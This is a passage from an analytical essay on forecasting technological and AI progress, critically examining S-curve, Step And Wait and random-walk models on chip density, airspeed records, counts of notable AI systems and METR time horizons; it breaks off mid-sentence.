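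These two points can't support a Fisher-Pry projection, which would put reinforcement learning at 90% before the end of 2025, because they come from different companies with different budgets and one of them is measured in dollars. A usable series would need the split for successive models from one laboratory, counted the same way each time, including the failed runs and experiments that published costs usually leave out.

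Pretraining's share of computing power can fall while pretraining runs keep growing, because total computing power is growing too. Similarly, Smil estimates that fossil fuels overtook wood and other plant fuels in the 1890s, yet the world roughly doubled its use of plant fuels during the twentieth century. Shares of computing power also measure only inputs, so even perfect data on them would not show how much each driver contributes to capabilities, which is what a forecaster of capabilities wants to know.

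Pretraining and reasoning training do not have clear shares of AI capability. Car and carriage trips can be added together because one replaces the other, and oil and coal can be compared by the energy they supply. Reasoning training, by contrast, starts from a pretrained model. Without one, reinforcement learning would have almost nothing to strengthen, since a model that produces random text hardly ever solves a problem by chance. If the two drivers multiply each other's effect, neither accounts for a definite percentage of the result, just as neither width nor height accounts for a definite percentage of a rectangle's area. Only growth in capability can be divided between them. If pretraining doubles capability and reasoning training quadruples it, reasoning training accounts for two of the three doublings, but finding those numbers requires training models with and without each driver.

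Reasoning training therefore builds on pretraining more than it replaces it. In Lotka-Volterra terms, each makes the other more effective while the two compete for chips. Customers do switch from models without reasoning to models with it, and the Norton-Bass model could describe that substitution. But it would measure adoption, which can reach 100% while capabilities are still rising, or stay low after capabilities have jumped. Fitting separate S-curves to the capabilities of base models and reasoning models avoids this problem, but it has the difficulties of fitting S-curves to early data.

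### Before the successor launches

Marchetti and Nakicenovic argued that energy forecasters can look several decades ahead without knowing when new technologies will launch. A new energy source needs about 100 years to go from 1% to 50% of the market, so they expected it to have little effect on its competitors in the first 50. The Fisher-Pry formula supports this, because it puts the newcomer's share at 1/(1 + √99), or about 9%, halfway through that period. In their test from 1920, the absence of nuclear energy made no difference up to 1970.

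By the same argument, an AI forecaster would have very little time. If a new driver went from 1% to 50% of training computing power in two years, it would reach 9% after one. The shift could also take much less than two years. Mercure's reasons for slow change hardly apply to AI, so the slow pace of energy transitions is no guide to how quickly a new driver could matter. Laboratories replace their models within months, and they can move existing chips from one kind of training to another without waiting for anything to wear out.

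A substitution model can still give a conditional forecast: if the next driver starts on this date and has this ceiling, progress will follow this curve. The date makes a large difference. In the previous section's example, ceilings grow fourfold, midpoints are two years apart and the width is 0.4 years. If the next driver is the last and arrives a year late, capability at its originally expected midpoint is half what it would have been with an on-time arrival. The model cannot narrow down the date before the new driver appears.

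## Moore's law and other long trends as a series of steps

Some older technologies have decades of records and have passed through half a dozen drivers of progress, many more than AI has had. Researchers can use these records to check whether progress came in steps, and whether a forecaster who expected steps would have done better than one who extended a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

### Six waves in chip density

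Gordon Moore observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the doubling time to two years. Some of this growth came from bigger chips, whose area doubled every 8.3 years. To isolate the effect of smaller transistors, Burg and Ausubel measured density, the number of transistors per square millimetre. They took each year's densest product from Fairchild Semiconductor and Intel between 1959 and 2013 and fitted three models on a logarithmic scale. Intel stopped publishing the figures after 2013.

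| Model | Root mean square error | AICc |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two exponentials, joined in 1973 | 0.071 | −26 |
| Two logistic waves | 0.034 | −40 |
| Six logistic waves | 0.008 | −46 |

The corrected Akaike information criterion (AICc) rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, and a lower score is better. By the usual conversion, the data favour two waves over the exponentials by about 1,100 to 1, and six waves over two by about 20 to 1. Burg and Ausubel's exponential baseline doubles every 17 months until 1973 and every 33 months afterwards. They did not test a single exponential, but it could not have fitted more closely, because it is the special case in which the two doubling times are equal.

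The six waves are fairly regular. The last column of this table compares each wave's ceiling with the one before.

| Midpoint of wave | Years from 10% to 90% | Rise in ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1966 | 6.1 | |
| 1972 | 5.5 | 19-fold |
| 1980 | 7.5 | 8-fold |
| 1991 | 5.3 | 11-fold |
| 1999 | 4.9 | 22-fold |
| 2008 | 9.5 | about 13-fold |

The last figure uses the confidence interval for the final ceiling, because the printed estimate lies far outside it and is probably a misprint. Midpoints are 6 to 11 years apart, 8.4 on average. After each rise, density hardly grew for at least three years, so fast progress took up only about two-thirds of the period. The derivation of a steady exponential from stacked S-curves requires steps of constant size and spacing. Both vary here, but little enough for the total to stay close to a trend.

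Six may not be the right number of waves. The six-wave model has 18 parameters for at most 55 yearly points, and Burg and Ausubel held back no years to test it. They chose starting values for the fit with an algorithm that searched for a steep rise followed by at least four nearly flat years, so they were looking for plateaus from the outset. They also present the two-wave model, with midpoints in 1979 and 2008, as a good description of the same data. A forecaster would expect the next wave about 29 years after the last under the two-wave model, but after about eight years under the six-wave model.

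Burg and Ausubel suggest a cause for most of the waves, though they matched causes to waves only after identifying the waves. The planar transistor of 1959 may explain the wave centred on 1966, the metal-oxide-semiconductor transistor of 1964 the one centred on 1972, and Intel's silicon gate process of 1971 the one centred on 1980. If so, people in the industry could have seen each of these drivers seven to nine years before the midpoint of its wave. But in 1982 researchers demonstrated deep-ultraviolet lithography, the suggested cause of the final wave, 26 years before that wave's midpoint.

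They end with what they call "a speculative leap", a larger logistic curve drawn through the six midpoints, much as Marchetti and his co-authors did for the American population. This curve projects one or possibly two more waves before density levels off.

### The Step And Wait model

Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, tested whether steps help with forecasting, using a model they called Step And Wait, or SAW. Performance stays flat, jumps, and stays flat again. One equation gives the expected size of a jump, J, measured as a change in log performance, and another gives the expected wait, T, before the next one:

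E(Jⱼ) = M · a · exp(r · Tⱼ + effects of covariates)

E(Tⱼ₊₁) = K · b · exp(s · Jⱼ + effects of covariates)

The constants M and K are common to all technologies, while a and b are specific to each technology and set its typical step and wait. A positive r means larger steps tend to follow longer waits, and a positive s means longer waits tend to follow larger steps. The covariates are the technology's year of introduction, its order of entry into its market, the number of rivals, the number of steps so far and the average wait so far. Actual steps and waits vary around these expected values according to a gamma distribution, a flexible distribution for positive quantities.

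Without the covariates, the forecast of the next step reduces to a weighted average:

next step = w · (the technology's own average step) + (1 − w) · (the typical step of all technologies)

w = M · n / (M · n + c)

Here n is the number of steps the technology has taken, and c is a constant that is larger when technologies resemble one another more. A new technology has n = 0, so its forecast comes entirely from the other technologies. As n grows, its own history gets more weight. The forecast of the next wait works the same way, with K in place of M. The fitted model predicts an improvement of about 42% every 15 months for magnetic storage and about 12% every 20 years for incandescent lamps.

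Sood and colleagues collected data on 25 technologies in six markets: lighting, printers, monitors, computer storage, data transfer and car batteries. For each year, they recorded the best performance of any product on sale. They held out the last five years, 2005 to 2009, and forecast them with SAW and eight other methods, including an exponential, a logistic, the Bass curve and the Gompertz curve, an S-curve that approaches its ceiling more slowly than it leaves its floor. For a fair comparison, they used information from other technologies to fit the competing curves too, and shifted each curve to pass through the last known point. The table gives the median error across technologies on a logarithmic scale, where 0.13 means a forecast was off by about 14% and 0.45 means it was off by about 57%.

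| Method | Without covariates | With covariates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Step And Wait | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| No change | 0.24 | |
| Logistic | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Bass | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Gompertz | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Exponential (Moore's law) | 0.45 | 0.30 |

SAW had the lowest median error in both columns. But a forecast of no change for five years came close to it when neither used covariates, and had about half the error of the exponential. Much of SAW's advantage therefore comes from predicting that a technology will stand still.

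Sood and colleagues also report results for individual technologies, which are less favourable to SAW. With covariates, SAW was closer than the exponential for 13 technologies and further off for 12. Its mean error was 0.41, against 0.42 for the exponential, so its advantage almost disappears when large misses count in full. SAW's error was zero for five technologies, including arc lamps and optical storage. Its forecasts were off by a factor of about four for LED lighting and laser printers, and by a factor of five for magneto-optical disks. The exponential missed these three by less, but still by factors of 2.6 to 3.7.

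Sood and colleagues also conclude that Moore's law does not hold across markets, since almost all the technologies improved much more slowly than a doubling every 18 months. This rules out a single growth rate for all technologies, but each could still follow its own exponential.

### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested that possibility on the costs of technologies as varied as transistors, milk and polystyrene. Let yₜ be the logarithm of a technology's unit cost in year t. Their model is a random walk with drift:

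yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

The drift μ is the average yearly change, negative for a technology that is getting cheaper, and nₜ is a random shock with standard deviation K (a different K from the one in SAW). Shocks in a random walk are permanent, so the forecast starts from the latest cost, whereas with a straight line fitted to past costs, a bad year counts as a temporary departure from the trend.

To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond estimate the drift as the average of the last m yearly changes. Every cost between the first and last cancels out of that average, leaving μ̂ = (yₜ − yₜ₋ₘ)/m. The forecast is yₜ + μ̂τ, and its error is

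τ(μ − μ̂) + (the sum of the next τ shocks)

The average of m changes has variance K²/m, so the first term has variance K²τ²/m. The shocks add τK². Together they give

variance of the error = K² · (τ + τ²/m)

Over short horizons, most of the forecast error comes from the shocks. When τ = m, so that the forecast horizon is as long as the period covered by the data, the shocks and the error in the estimated growth rate contribute equally. Beyond that, most of the error comes from the growth rate. With five yearly changes to learn from, the typical error is 1.1 times K one year ahead, 3.2 times K at five years and 10 times K at twenty. With thirty yearly changes, the twenty-year error falls to 5.8 times K. In practice a forecaster must also estimate K, so Farmer and Lafond measure each squared error in units of the estimated K² and multiply the expected value by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 when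 m is 5.

They checked the formula by placing themselves at every possible date in the past and forecasting from the five most recent changes. This produced 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large. To explain the gap, Farmer and Lafond let part of each year's shock carry over into the next:

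yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = μ + vₜ + θ · vₜ₋₁

With θ = 0.63, the predicted errors matched the observed ones at nearly every horizon. This match is in-sample, because θ was chosen to produce it. Averaging the estimates from individual technologies gives a θ of only about 0.25. Forecasts more than 11 years ahead were slightly too optimistic.

Farmer and Lafond also found that forecast errors fell as they lengthened the window of past data from 4 yearly changes to 16. If growth rates changed often, old data would mislead, and forecasts based on a short recent window would do best. Breaks in the trend occur in their data, but they write that these are not large or common enough to "over-ride our ability to forecast". These results count against frequent switches of growth rate in the typical technology, though they can't rule out one large switch in a particular technology.

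They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. Someone forecasting at the time would not have known which technologies to drop.

"How Predictable Is Technological Progress?" forecasts the price of solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013 and had been getting about 10% cheaper each year. Extending that single exponential trend to 2030 gives a central forecast of about $0.15 per watt. Based on the record of past forecast errors, the chance of a higher price in 2030 than in 2013 is roughly 5%.

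More information about a technology may not improve such forecasts much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a follow-up by Lafond, Farmer and colleagues, tested Wright's law, under which cost falls as cumulative production grows. Forecasts based on Wright's law usually missed in the same direction as those based on the time trend, and by a similar amount.

### Why the two tests disagree

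Sood and colleagues found that the exponential forecast poorly, while Farmer and Lafond found it reliable enough to attach probabilities to its forecasts. They differ partly because Sood and colleagues tracked the best product on sale, which is a record and can only stay level or jump. Farmer and Lafond tracked unit cost, which can fall gradually, and yearly averages smooth out any remaining jumps. *Moore, Kryder vs. SAW* (DSHR's Blog, 2013) gives an example from hard disks on sale in a shop. The cheapest of the new 4-terabyte drives cost 6.7 cents per gigabyte, compared with 4.3 cents for the older 3-terabyte drives. Storage density had jumped with the new generation, but the cost of storage typically falls over a generation's life. A chart of the best AI model to date is also a record, so it too will have flat stretches between releases.

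The two studies also used different forecast horizons and tested different aspects of the forecasts. In the fitted SAW model, the median technology goes about 4.5 years between steps, so a five-year test contains roughly one step. Suppose, for illustration, that steps of 65%, or 0.5 in log units, arrive at random once every four years on average. The chance of no step is 78% over one year, 29% over five and under 1% over twenty. A random walk with a drift of 0.125 a year and a K of 0.25 has the same mean and variance as this step process at every horizon.

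The same technology can therefore support both findings. For the first 2.8 years, forecasting no change gives the smallest average absolute error, because a step is less likely than not, but forecasting the drift gives the smallest average squared error, because it allows for the occasional large jump. Sood and colleagues took the median of absolute errors over five years, which favours a model that often predicts no change. Farmer and Lafond scored squared errors over as many as twenty years, by which time individual steps have largely averaged out. They also checked whether the errors were as large as predicted, so a poor central forecast could still pass if its error bars were wide enough.

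For someone who knows only the past series, SAW is therefore most useful over a period not much longer than the usual wait. Over such a period, a flat year or two is no sign that the trend has ended, and a jump is no sign that it has accelerated. Over several waits, the random walk gives much the same central forecast with less effort, and its error bars have been tested. Neither method identifies what will drive the next improvement. SAW predicts the date of the next step only by assuming that future waits will resemble past ones, in that technology or in others.

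### The airspeed record

Both methods fail when the steps stop. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes how three or four generations of engine, from propellers to jets, drove the record for the fastest aircraft. Each improved until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it.

The flight airspeed record rose by an average of 16 mph a year until the mid-1950s, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* (2020). In March 1956 Peter Twiss flew a British research jet, the Fairey Delta 2, at 1,132 mph, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. That flight raised the record by as much as 19 years of progress at the earlier pace would have. Measured from the record just before that flight, the average rise until 1965 was 129 mph a year. In July 1976 the Lockheed SR-71, an American reconnaissance aircraft, reached 2,194 mph, a record that still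 stood forty years later, according to *Eldon Joersz* (2016), an article by FAI, the international federation that certifies aviation records.

In 1965 the airspeed record was 2,070 mph. The random walk's drift depends only on the first and last points, and from 1956 to 1965 it was 6.7% a year. Extending that drift gives about 4,300 mph for 1976, nearly twice the speed the SR-71 reached that year, and 63,000 mph for 2016. The error formula would put very wide bands around the 2016 forecast, but they would still be centred on continued growth. A forecast of no change would have missed the 1976 record by only 6%. SAW would have allowed for a flat spell, but it always predicts another step and would have kept doing so after 1976.

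Astral Codex Ten says the speed series ended because the last engine reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h, the speed of the 1976 record, and nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor. The post calls that engine a ramjet, although FAI's *Eldon W. Joersz (USA)*, the official entry for the record, lists it as a turbojet. The post argues that a good engineer could have worked out the limit and a good economist the lack of demand. That is easier to claim afterwards, but evidence for both existed outside the speed series. For example, demand for the SR-71 itself was small, and Lockheed built only 32.

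## Three waves of AI fitted as three S-curves

The usual history of AI has three waves, with slumps in funding and interest between them. Research flourished in the 1950s and 1960s, and again in the 1980s. The current wave began around 2010 and comes from deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Guangyin Jin and colleagues fit a separate S-curve to each wave and add the three together. They concluded that AI was not close to a technological singularity, an irreversible transformation after AI surpasses people in every respect.

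### The fit

Their main data are a running total of notable AI systems from 1950 to 2023, in 60 yearly points. The website Our World in Data publishes the series from a list compiled by Epoch AI, a research organisation. Jin and colleagues fitted

N(t) = a₀ + Σᵢ aᵢ / (1 + e^(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ))

where a₀ is a starting level and each wave i has a ceiling aᵢ, a midpoint mᵢ and a width wᵢ. They chose the values that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible, using the Levenberg-Marquardt algorithm, which improves a starting guess step by step.

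| Midpoint of wave | Ceiling (systems) | Width (years) | Time range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1957 | 15 | 2.3 | 1950–1965 |
| 1993 | 63 | 7.3 | 1967–2020 |
| 2024 | 1,665 | 4.3 | 2009–2040 |

Each wave's time range extends two standard deviations on either side of the midpoint, where the standard deviation of a logistic is πw/√3, about 1.8 times the width w. By the end of the range, a wave has reached 97% of its ceiling. The paper's main forecast, that the present wave will fade around 2035 to 2040 unless a new breakthrough comes, is based on this range. On the fitted curve, about 96 notable systems a year appear at the peak, 29 a year in 2035 and 10 a year in 2040. The running total in 2040 is a little over twice its 2023 level.

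### Rival curves

Guangyin Jin and colleagues compared their curve with four others. A lower Akaike information criterion (AIC) is better, as with the corrected version that Burg and Ausubel used. R² is the fraction of the variation in the data that a curve reproduces.

| Curve | AIC | R² | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three logistics | 168.6 | 0.9996 | 3% |
| Log-periodic power law | 168.9 | 0.9995 | 15% |
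| One logistic | 371.1 | 0.985 | 50% |
| Exponential | 443.7 | 0.945 | 35% |
| Polynomial | 467.9 | 0.923 | 122% |

They write that the exponential's poor result "strongly refutes" the view that AI will keep growing exponentially, but they tested a weak version of the exponential. Their two published scores, AIC and reduced chi-square, depend only on the squared error and the number of free parameters, so the number of parameters can be calculated from the scores. It is nine for the three logistics, three for the single logistic and the polynomial, and one for the exponential. The nine suggests that they held a₀ fixed. An exponential normally has two parameters, a level and a growth rate. For a fairer comparison, they could also have let the growth rate change once or twice, as Burg and Ausubel did for chips.

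The log-periodic power law fits almost as well as the three logistics. Financial analysts use it to model bubbles, and in its usual form growth accelerates, with increasingly rapid oscillations, until the slope becomes infinite at a critical date. Converted to odds in the usual way, the AIC scores favour the three logistics by only about 1.2 to 1. The data therefore hardly distinguish a curve that is about to level off from one that normally describes runaway growth. The three logistics have a much smaller average percentage error, but this measure gives the small totals of the early decades as much weight as recent ones, and fitting those decades well helps little with forecasting.

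The scores also overstate the strength of the evidence. Any system from 2010 that Epoch AI missed lowers the running total for that year and every later one, so the errors are correlated. This form of AIC is calculated as if the 60 points were independent. Because a running total never falls, almost any rising curve has a high R². Even the polynomial, with an average error of 122%, has an R² of 0.92. All the scores are in-sample because Jin and colleagues held back no years to test forecasts.

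### Why a ceiling fitted early is uncertain

A logistic's growth rate, g, falls steadily as the curve approaches its ceiling. If the growth rate starts at g₀ = 1/w, then by the time the curve reaches a level y it is

g = g₀ · (1 − y/L)

where L is the ceiling. Rearranging gives

L = y / (1 − g/g₀)

A forecaster who fits a logistic is therefore estimating how far growth has slowed. Early on, g/g₀ is close to 1 and the formula divides by a number close to zero, so a small error in the growth rate becomes a large error in the ceiling. The table shows the estimated ceiling when the true ceiling is 1,000 and the estimate of g/g₀ is off by 0.05 in either direction.

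| Share of ceiling reached | True g/g₀ | Ceiling if estimate is too low | Ceiling if estimate is too high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.95 | 500 | none |
| 10% | 0.90 | 667 | 2,000 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 833 | 1,250 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 909 | 1,111 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 947 | 1,059 |

At 5% of the true ceiling, the higher estimate implies that growth has not slowed, so the fitted curve has no ceiling. At the midpoint, the same error moves the estimated ceiling by only about 10%.

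The data on notable systems end at about 42% of the current wave's fitted ceiling, so they give some basis for estimating it. In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin and colleagues also fitted separate curves to systems from universities, industry and collaborations between the two. These three fits should add up to the fit for all systems, which provides a check on the ceiling.

| | One fit to all systems | Three separate fits added |
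| --- | --- | --- |
| Systems by 2023 | 771 | 768 |
| New systems in 2026 | 95 | 67 |
| Systems by 2040 | 1,699 | 1,247 |
| Final ceiling | 1,743 | 1,255 |

The single fit to the total and the separate fits for universities, collaborations and industry agree almost perfectly on the past and then diverge. The single fit projects about 970 more notable systems after 2023, while the separate fits together project about 490. The separate fits put the midpoint of the current wave at about 2018 for universities, 2022 for collaborations and 2023 for industry, but the single fit puts it in 2024, later than all three.

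The paper's confidence bands don't reflect this uncertainty. Jin and colleagues calculated them with a formula similar to the one for a straight-line regression, which ignores uncertainty in a logistic's ceiling or midpoint. With their reported error variance, the formula gives a 95% band of about two systems or fewer on either side of the forecast for 2040, while their own two forecasts for that year differ by about 450 systems.

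The ceiling also depends on the choice of curve. A Gompertz curve grows fastest at about 37% of its ceiling, compared with half for a logistic. If the current wave's growth peaked at the same number of systems but then followed a Gompertz curve, its ceiling would be about 2,260 systems instead of 1,665. No ceiling is needed if the yearly number of new systems stops rising. A logistic is almost a straight line near its midpoint, so a steady 95 new systems a year would match it closely for a few years. The total would then reach about 2,390 by 2040 and continue to rise.

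### What the counts measure

The forecast covers the number of notable systems, not their capabilities. Each system counts once, whether it is a checkers program from the 1950s or GPT-4. If a few expensive general-purpose models replaced dozens of specialised ones, the count could grow more slowly while capabilities rose faster. METR's time horizons, for example, have doubled about every three months since 2024, the year when the current wave begins to slow according to the fit.

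Taken literally, the S-curve also predicts that without a fourth wave, people would eventually stop building notable AI systems, because a running total levels off only when nothing new is added. A slump in AI research would flatten the total rather than lower it, which makes the timing of waves hard to see. The fit puts the middle wave's fastest growth in 1993, when many histories place AI in a slump. For universities alone, the midpoint is 1986, which fits the usual history better. For industry alone, the same wave runs from 1950 to 2046, outlasting the deep-learning wave, which ends in 2033. Jin and colleagues interpret the long middle wave as a bridge between generations of the technology, but it may simply be a curve stretched to cover several decades in which industry produced few notable systems.

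The most recent counts matter most for the ceiling but are also the least reliable. According to Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication*, the compilers have less evidence about the impact of systems built since 2020 and rely partly on their own judgment. If they later add systems they overlooked, the recent totals will rise and the apparent slowdown may shrink. Our World in Data was still updating the series in September 2026, so the forecast of 95 or 67 new systems in 2026 should eventually be testable. However, an unexpected count could reflect a change in what the compilers consider notable.

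Guangyin Jin and colleagues checked their result against a running total of AI papers on the preprint server arXiv from 2008 to 2023. They fitted a single logistic, because almost all those years belong to the current wave. The curve has a ceiling of about 389,000 papers, a midpoint in 2024 or 2025 and a time range of 2014 to 2036, which agrees fairly well with the first fit. This agreement is weak evidence that the method can find a ceiling, because both series measure research activity over much the same years and stop at the end of 2023, just before the supposed midpoint. The fits to individual fields give more specific predictions. The one for papers on language implies about 4,000 new papers in 2023, 3,700 in 2024 and 3,100 in 2025, a decline that would have started just after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

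The paper also fitted logistic curves to the number of internet users and to the average number of transistors on new graphics chips, which developers use to train AI. Both curves flatten after 2035, which the paper treats as a sign that data and computing power will become bottlenecks. But neither curve measures the whole supply of data or computing power, because people already online keep producing text and developers can buy more chips when each chip stops improving.

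### The missing fourth wave

The formula has no term for the arrival of a new wave, and Jin and colleagues chose the number of waves from the familiar history of AI. They expect a fourth to emerge quietly as the current one nears exhaustion, since earlier waves overlapped, but they give no date. The midpoints are 36 and 31 years apart. Similar spacing would put the next midpoint between 2056 and 2060, but two intervals are too few to support a forecast. The ceilings are no more regular, with the second about 4 times the first and the third about 26 times the second.

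A forecaster in 2000 who knew the exact fitted curves of the first two waves but nothing about deep learning would have predicted 78 notable systems for 2023, against about 770 in the data. Better estimates of those two waves' ceilings could not have prevented this tenfold error, because the growth came from deep learning, which was not in the model.

Jin and colleagues use the same construction as Kurzweil's cascade to argue that exponential growth will not continue. Kurzweil assumes that more curves will follow, while Jin and colleagues' dated forecast assumes that none arrives in time. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that such disagreements are mostly about how to interpret the history of technology, and a fit to past waves cannot settle them.

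### Waves chosen in advance

Another way to handle an unknown ceiling is to assume one. Barr (2026), in *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)*, does this for companies' adoption of AI. A company receives a score from 0 to 10, the average of six ratings for things such as its data systems and its use of AI in decisions. Barr then places it on a curve that adds three logistic waves:

| Wave | Ceiling | Steepness per month | Midpoint |
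| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional machine learning and automation | 4.0 | 0.38 | month 18 |
| Generative AI and agents | 3.5 | 0.42 | month 36 |
| Autonomous AI | 2.5 | 0.32 | month 60 |

The months are counted from the start of an idealised adoption programme, so they are not forecasts of when AI itself will improve. Barr places a company on the curve by solving for the month in which the curve equals the company's score. With these standard values, JPMorgan Chase's score of 8.22 corresponds to month 57, and the 3.80 scored by Zions, a smaller bank, corresponds to month 25.

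Barr did not estimate any of these values from company results. Barr made the ceilings add up to 10 and took their proportions from research on how general-purpose technologies spread. The steepness values come from typical timelines for adopting business technology, and the autonomous wave is slower because an early evaluation found AI agents limited. Barr describes it as 30% slower than the generative wave, although its steepness of 0.32 is only 24% below the generative wave's 0.42. The sensitivity tests vary the steepness by 20% and the midpoints by six months but keep the ceilings fixed.

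Moving the last midpoint by six months moves JPMorgan's position by almost exactly six months, so the 32-month gap between the banks largely results from the assumptions. Barr ranks ten companies by their 2021 scores and by the later change in their profit margins, and reports a correlation of 0.82 between the two rankings. But the scores come from the ratings, not the curve, so any other set of waves would give the same result.

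## Base models and reasoning as two S-curves

METR's time horizons measure, within limits, what AI systems can do, which a count of notable systems does not. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted S-curves to these time horizons and argued that the data METR had read as exponential growth fit an approaching plateau about as well. The paper first fitted one S-curve to the whole series, then built a model with two, in which reasoning training multiplies the capability of a base model.

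### One curve through the whole series

Ge and colleagues used the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from OpenAI's GPT-2 of February 2019 to its GPT-5.1 Codex Max of 19 November 2025. Their first curve is

h(d) = γ · σ(δ₁ · d + δ₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here h is the time horizon of a model released on date d, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the width and midpoint. The estimated midpoint, or inflection, is 6 June 2025. On this curve, progress in hours per year had already peaked by the time of writing in February 2026. METR also tried an S-curve in 2025, but found an inflection far in the future.

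A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its midpoint, so the ceiling is twice the curve's value there. The LessWrong user tdko lists METR's original readings for the models released on either side of the midpoint: 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April and 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4 in July. A curve passing between them is at about 1 hour 43 minutes in early June, which puts the ceiling near 3 hours 25 minutes. Allowing for small errors in the fit, the ceiling is between three and four hours.

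### Squared error in minutes

Ge and colleagues chose the curve that minimises the squared difference between fitted and measured horizons, in ordinary units of time. If a curve misses a horizon h by a fraction ε, the squared error is (ε · h)², so each model counts in proportion to the square of its horizon.

If a curve predicts twice the measured horizon, its squared error is 16 for a model with a horizon of 4 minutes and 18,769, nearly 1,200 times as much, for GPT-5, which was originally measured at 137 minutes. Even a 10% error on GPT-5 gives a squared error of 188, about twelve times that of the doubled prediction for the 4-minute model. A curve can therefore be badly wrong in proportional terms about everything before 2024 while adding very little to the total squared error.

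This lets the fit follow the last few models. The horizon rose by 70 minutes in the seven months between o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which METR put at 2 hours 42 minutes. That rise is roughly straight on an ordinary axis, as is the middle of an S-curve.

METR fits its trends to the logarithm of the horizon, so a miss by a factor of two counts the same for GPT-2 as for GPT-5. A logistic has a single initial growth rate, and it has to stay close to that rate until the end of the data to match six years of fairly steady doubling. This pushes the inflection into the future. The choice of scale probably explains much of the disagreement about the inflection date, though METR's data also stopped earlier, in March 2025.

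### Reasoning as a multiplier

The two-part model is

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d) · T)

where T is 1 for a model with reasoning switched on and 0 otherwise. Both b, for base capability, and r, for reasoning, rise from 0 to 1 along logistic curves. A model without reasoning can reach a horizon of at most γ₁, and reasoning can multiply that by at most 1 + γ₂.

Suppose γ₁ is 30 minutes and γ₂ is 9. When base capability is at 80% of its ceiling and reasoning at 50%, a base model has a horizon of 24 minutes. Reasoning multiplies this by 5.5, to 132 minutes. Once both curves have levelled off, the horizon stays at 300 minutes.

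The fitted inflections are 21 November 2024 for base capability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. Ge and colleagues interpret this to mean that larger runs and more data raised base capability until the cost became prohibitive, and that reasoning then kept the total growing. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also credits reasoning models with a recent acceleration, which it finds on three of four metrics. But Ge and colleagues describe base capability as levelling off around 2023, well before the fitted inflection and before OpenAI released the first reasoning model.

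The data provide little information about base capability after the handover. The last model in the list without reasoning training is the 22 October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month before the estimated base inflection. Every later horizon is the product of both parts. A base that stalled while reasoning improved quickly would give much the same products as a base that kept improving while reasoning gained more slowly. The fit separates these two cases through its assumed logistic shapes. Measuring the horizons of newer models with reasoning switched off would be a much better way to separate them.

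The reasoning date is no more certain. It is based on at most seven models and falls more than six months after the newest of them, so Ge and colleagues had to estimate the ceiling from the part of the logistic where a small error in the growth rate changes that estimate most. They give both dates without a margin of error. Their single curve and their two-part model also place the midpoint of the latest phase of growth exactly a year apart.

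### The error table

Ge and colleagues also tried exponentials and splines (flexible curves made of polynomial pieces) for b and r. They compared all the models by mean squared error on the horizon. The paper gives no unit for these scores, but the horizons must be in minutes, since none in the data reached three hours. The last column below is the square root of the score.

| Curve | What the fit targeted | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
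| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single S-curve | Horizon | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two-part model, S-curves | Success on each task | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | Logarithm of the horizon | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two-part model, splines | Success on each task | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two-part model, exponentials | Success on each task | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The winning curve is the only one fitted by minimising the error in the table. The two-part exponential model becomes a single exponential when γ₂ is close to zero, so its best fit should have an error no higher than METR's 340, but its error is 2,875. The two-part S-curve model likewise includes the single S-curve as a special case, yet its error is more than seven times as large. A model can have a larger error than its own special case only if it was fitted to a different objective. Here, the fits maximised the likelihood of METR's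 task results, with mild prior assumptions about the parameters.

The table is therefore poor evidence for S-curves over exponentials. The same few large horizons also dominate every score. A single miss of 71 minutes on one of the 15 AI models would give METR's exponential its score of 340, even if it matched the other 14 exactly. Ge and colleagues concede that the different targets make the comparison unfair and that their own models have more parameters.

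### A product that can only slow down

Ge and colleagues support the two-part model with a theorem about a simpler one. Suppose k technologies each follow a logistic from 0 to 1, with inflections α apart, and capability is their product:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

Time x is in units of the logistics' common width, and α is at least 2. The theorem bounds f in three phases:

- Up to x = 0, before any inflection, f stays within a factor of 5 of an exponential with growth rate k.
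- Between there and the last inflection, f is roughly exp(−(α/2) · (k − x/α)²).
- After the last inflection, f lies between ¼ and its ceiling of 1.

The proof approximates each technology that has passed its inflection as a constant and each of the others as an exponential, then multiplies the approximations. The bound this gives for the last phase is loose. Direct calculation shows that f has reached at least 43% of its ceiling at the last inflection, so it can grow by at most a factor of 2.3 after that.

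Ge and colleagues call the middle phase "squared exponential growth", but its percentage growth rate falls throughout. The exponent is a negative square that shrinks towards zero, so the curve is the left half of a bell and rises less and less steeply on a logarithmic axis. They also note that growth weakens as each technology levels off.

The slowdown does not depend on the theorem's details. The logarithmic growth rate of σ(x) is 1 − σ(x), and the growth rates of multiplied factors add, so

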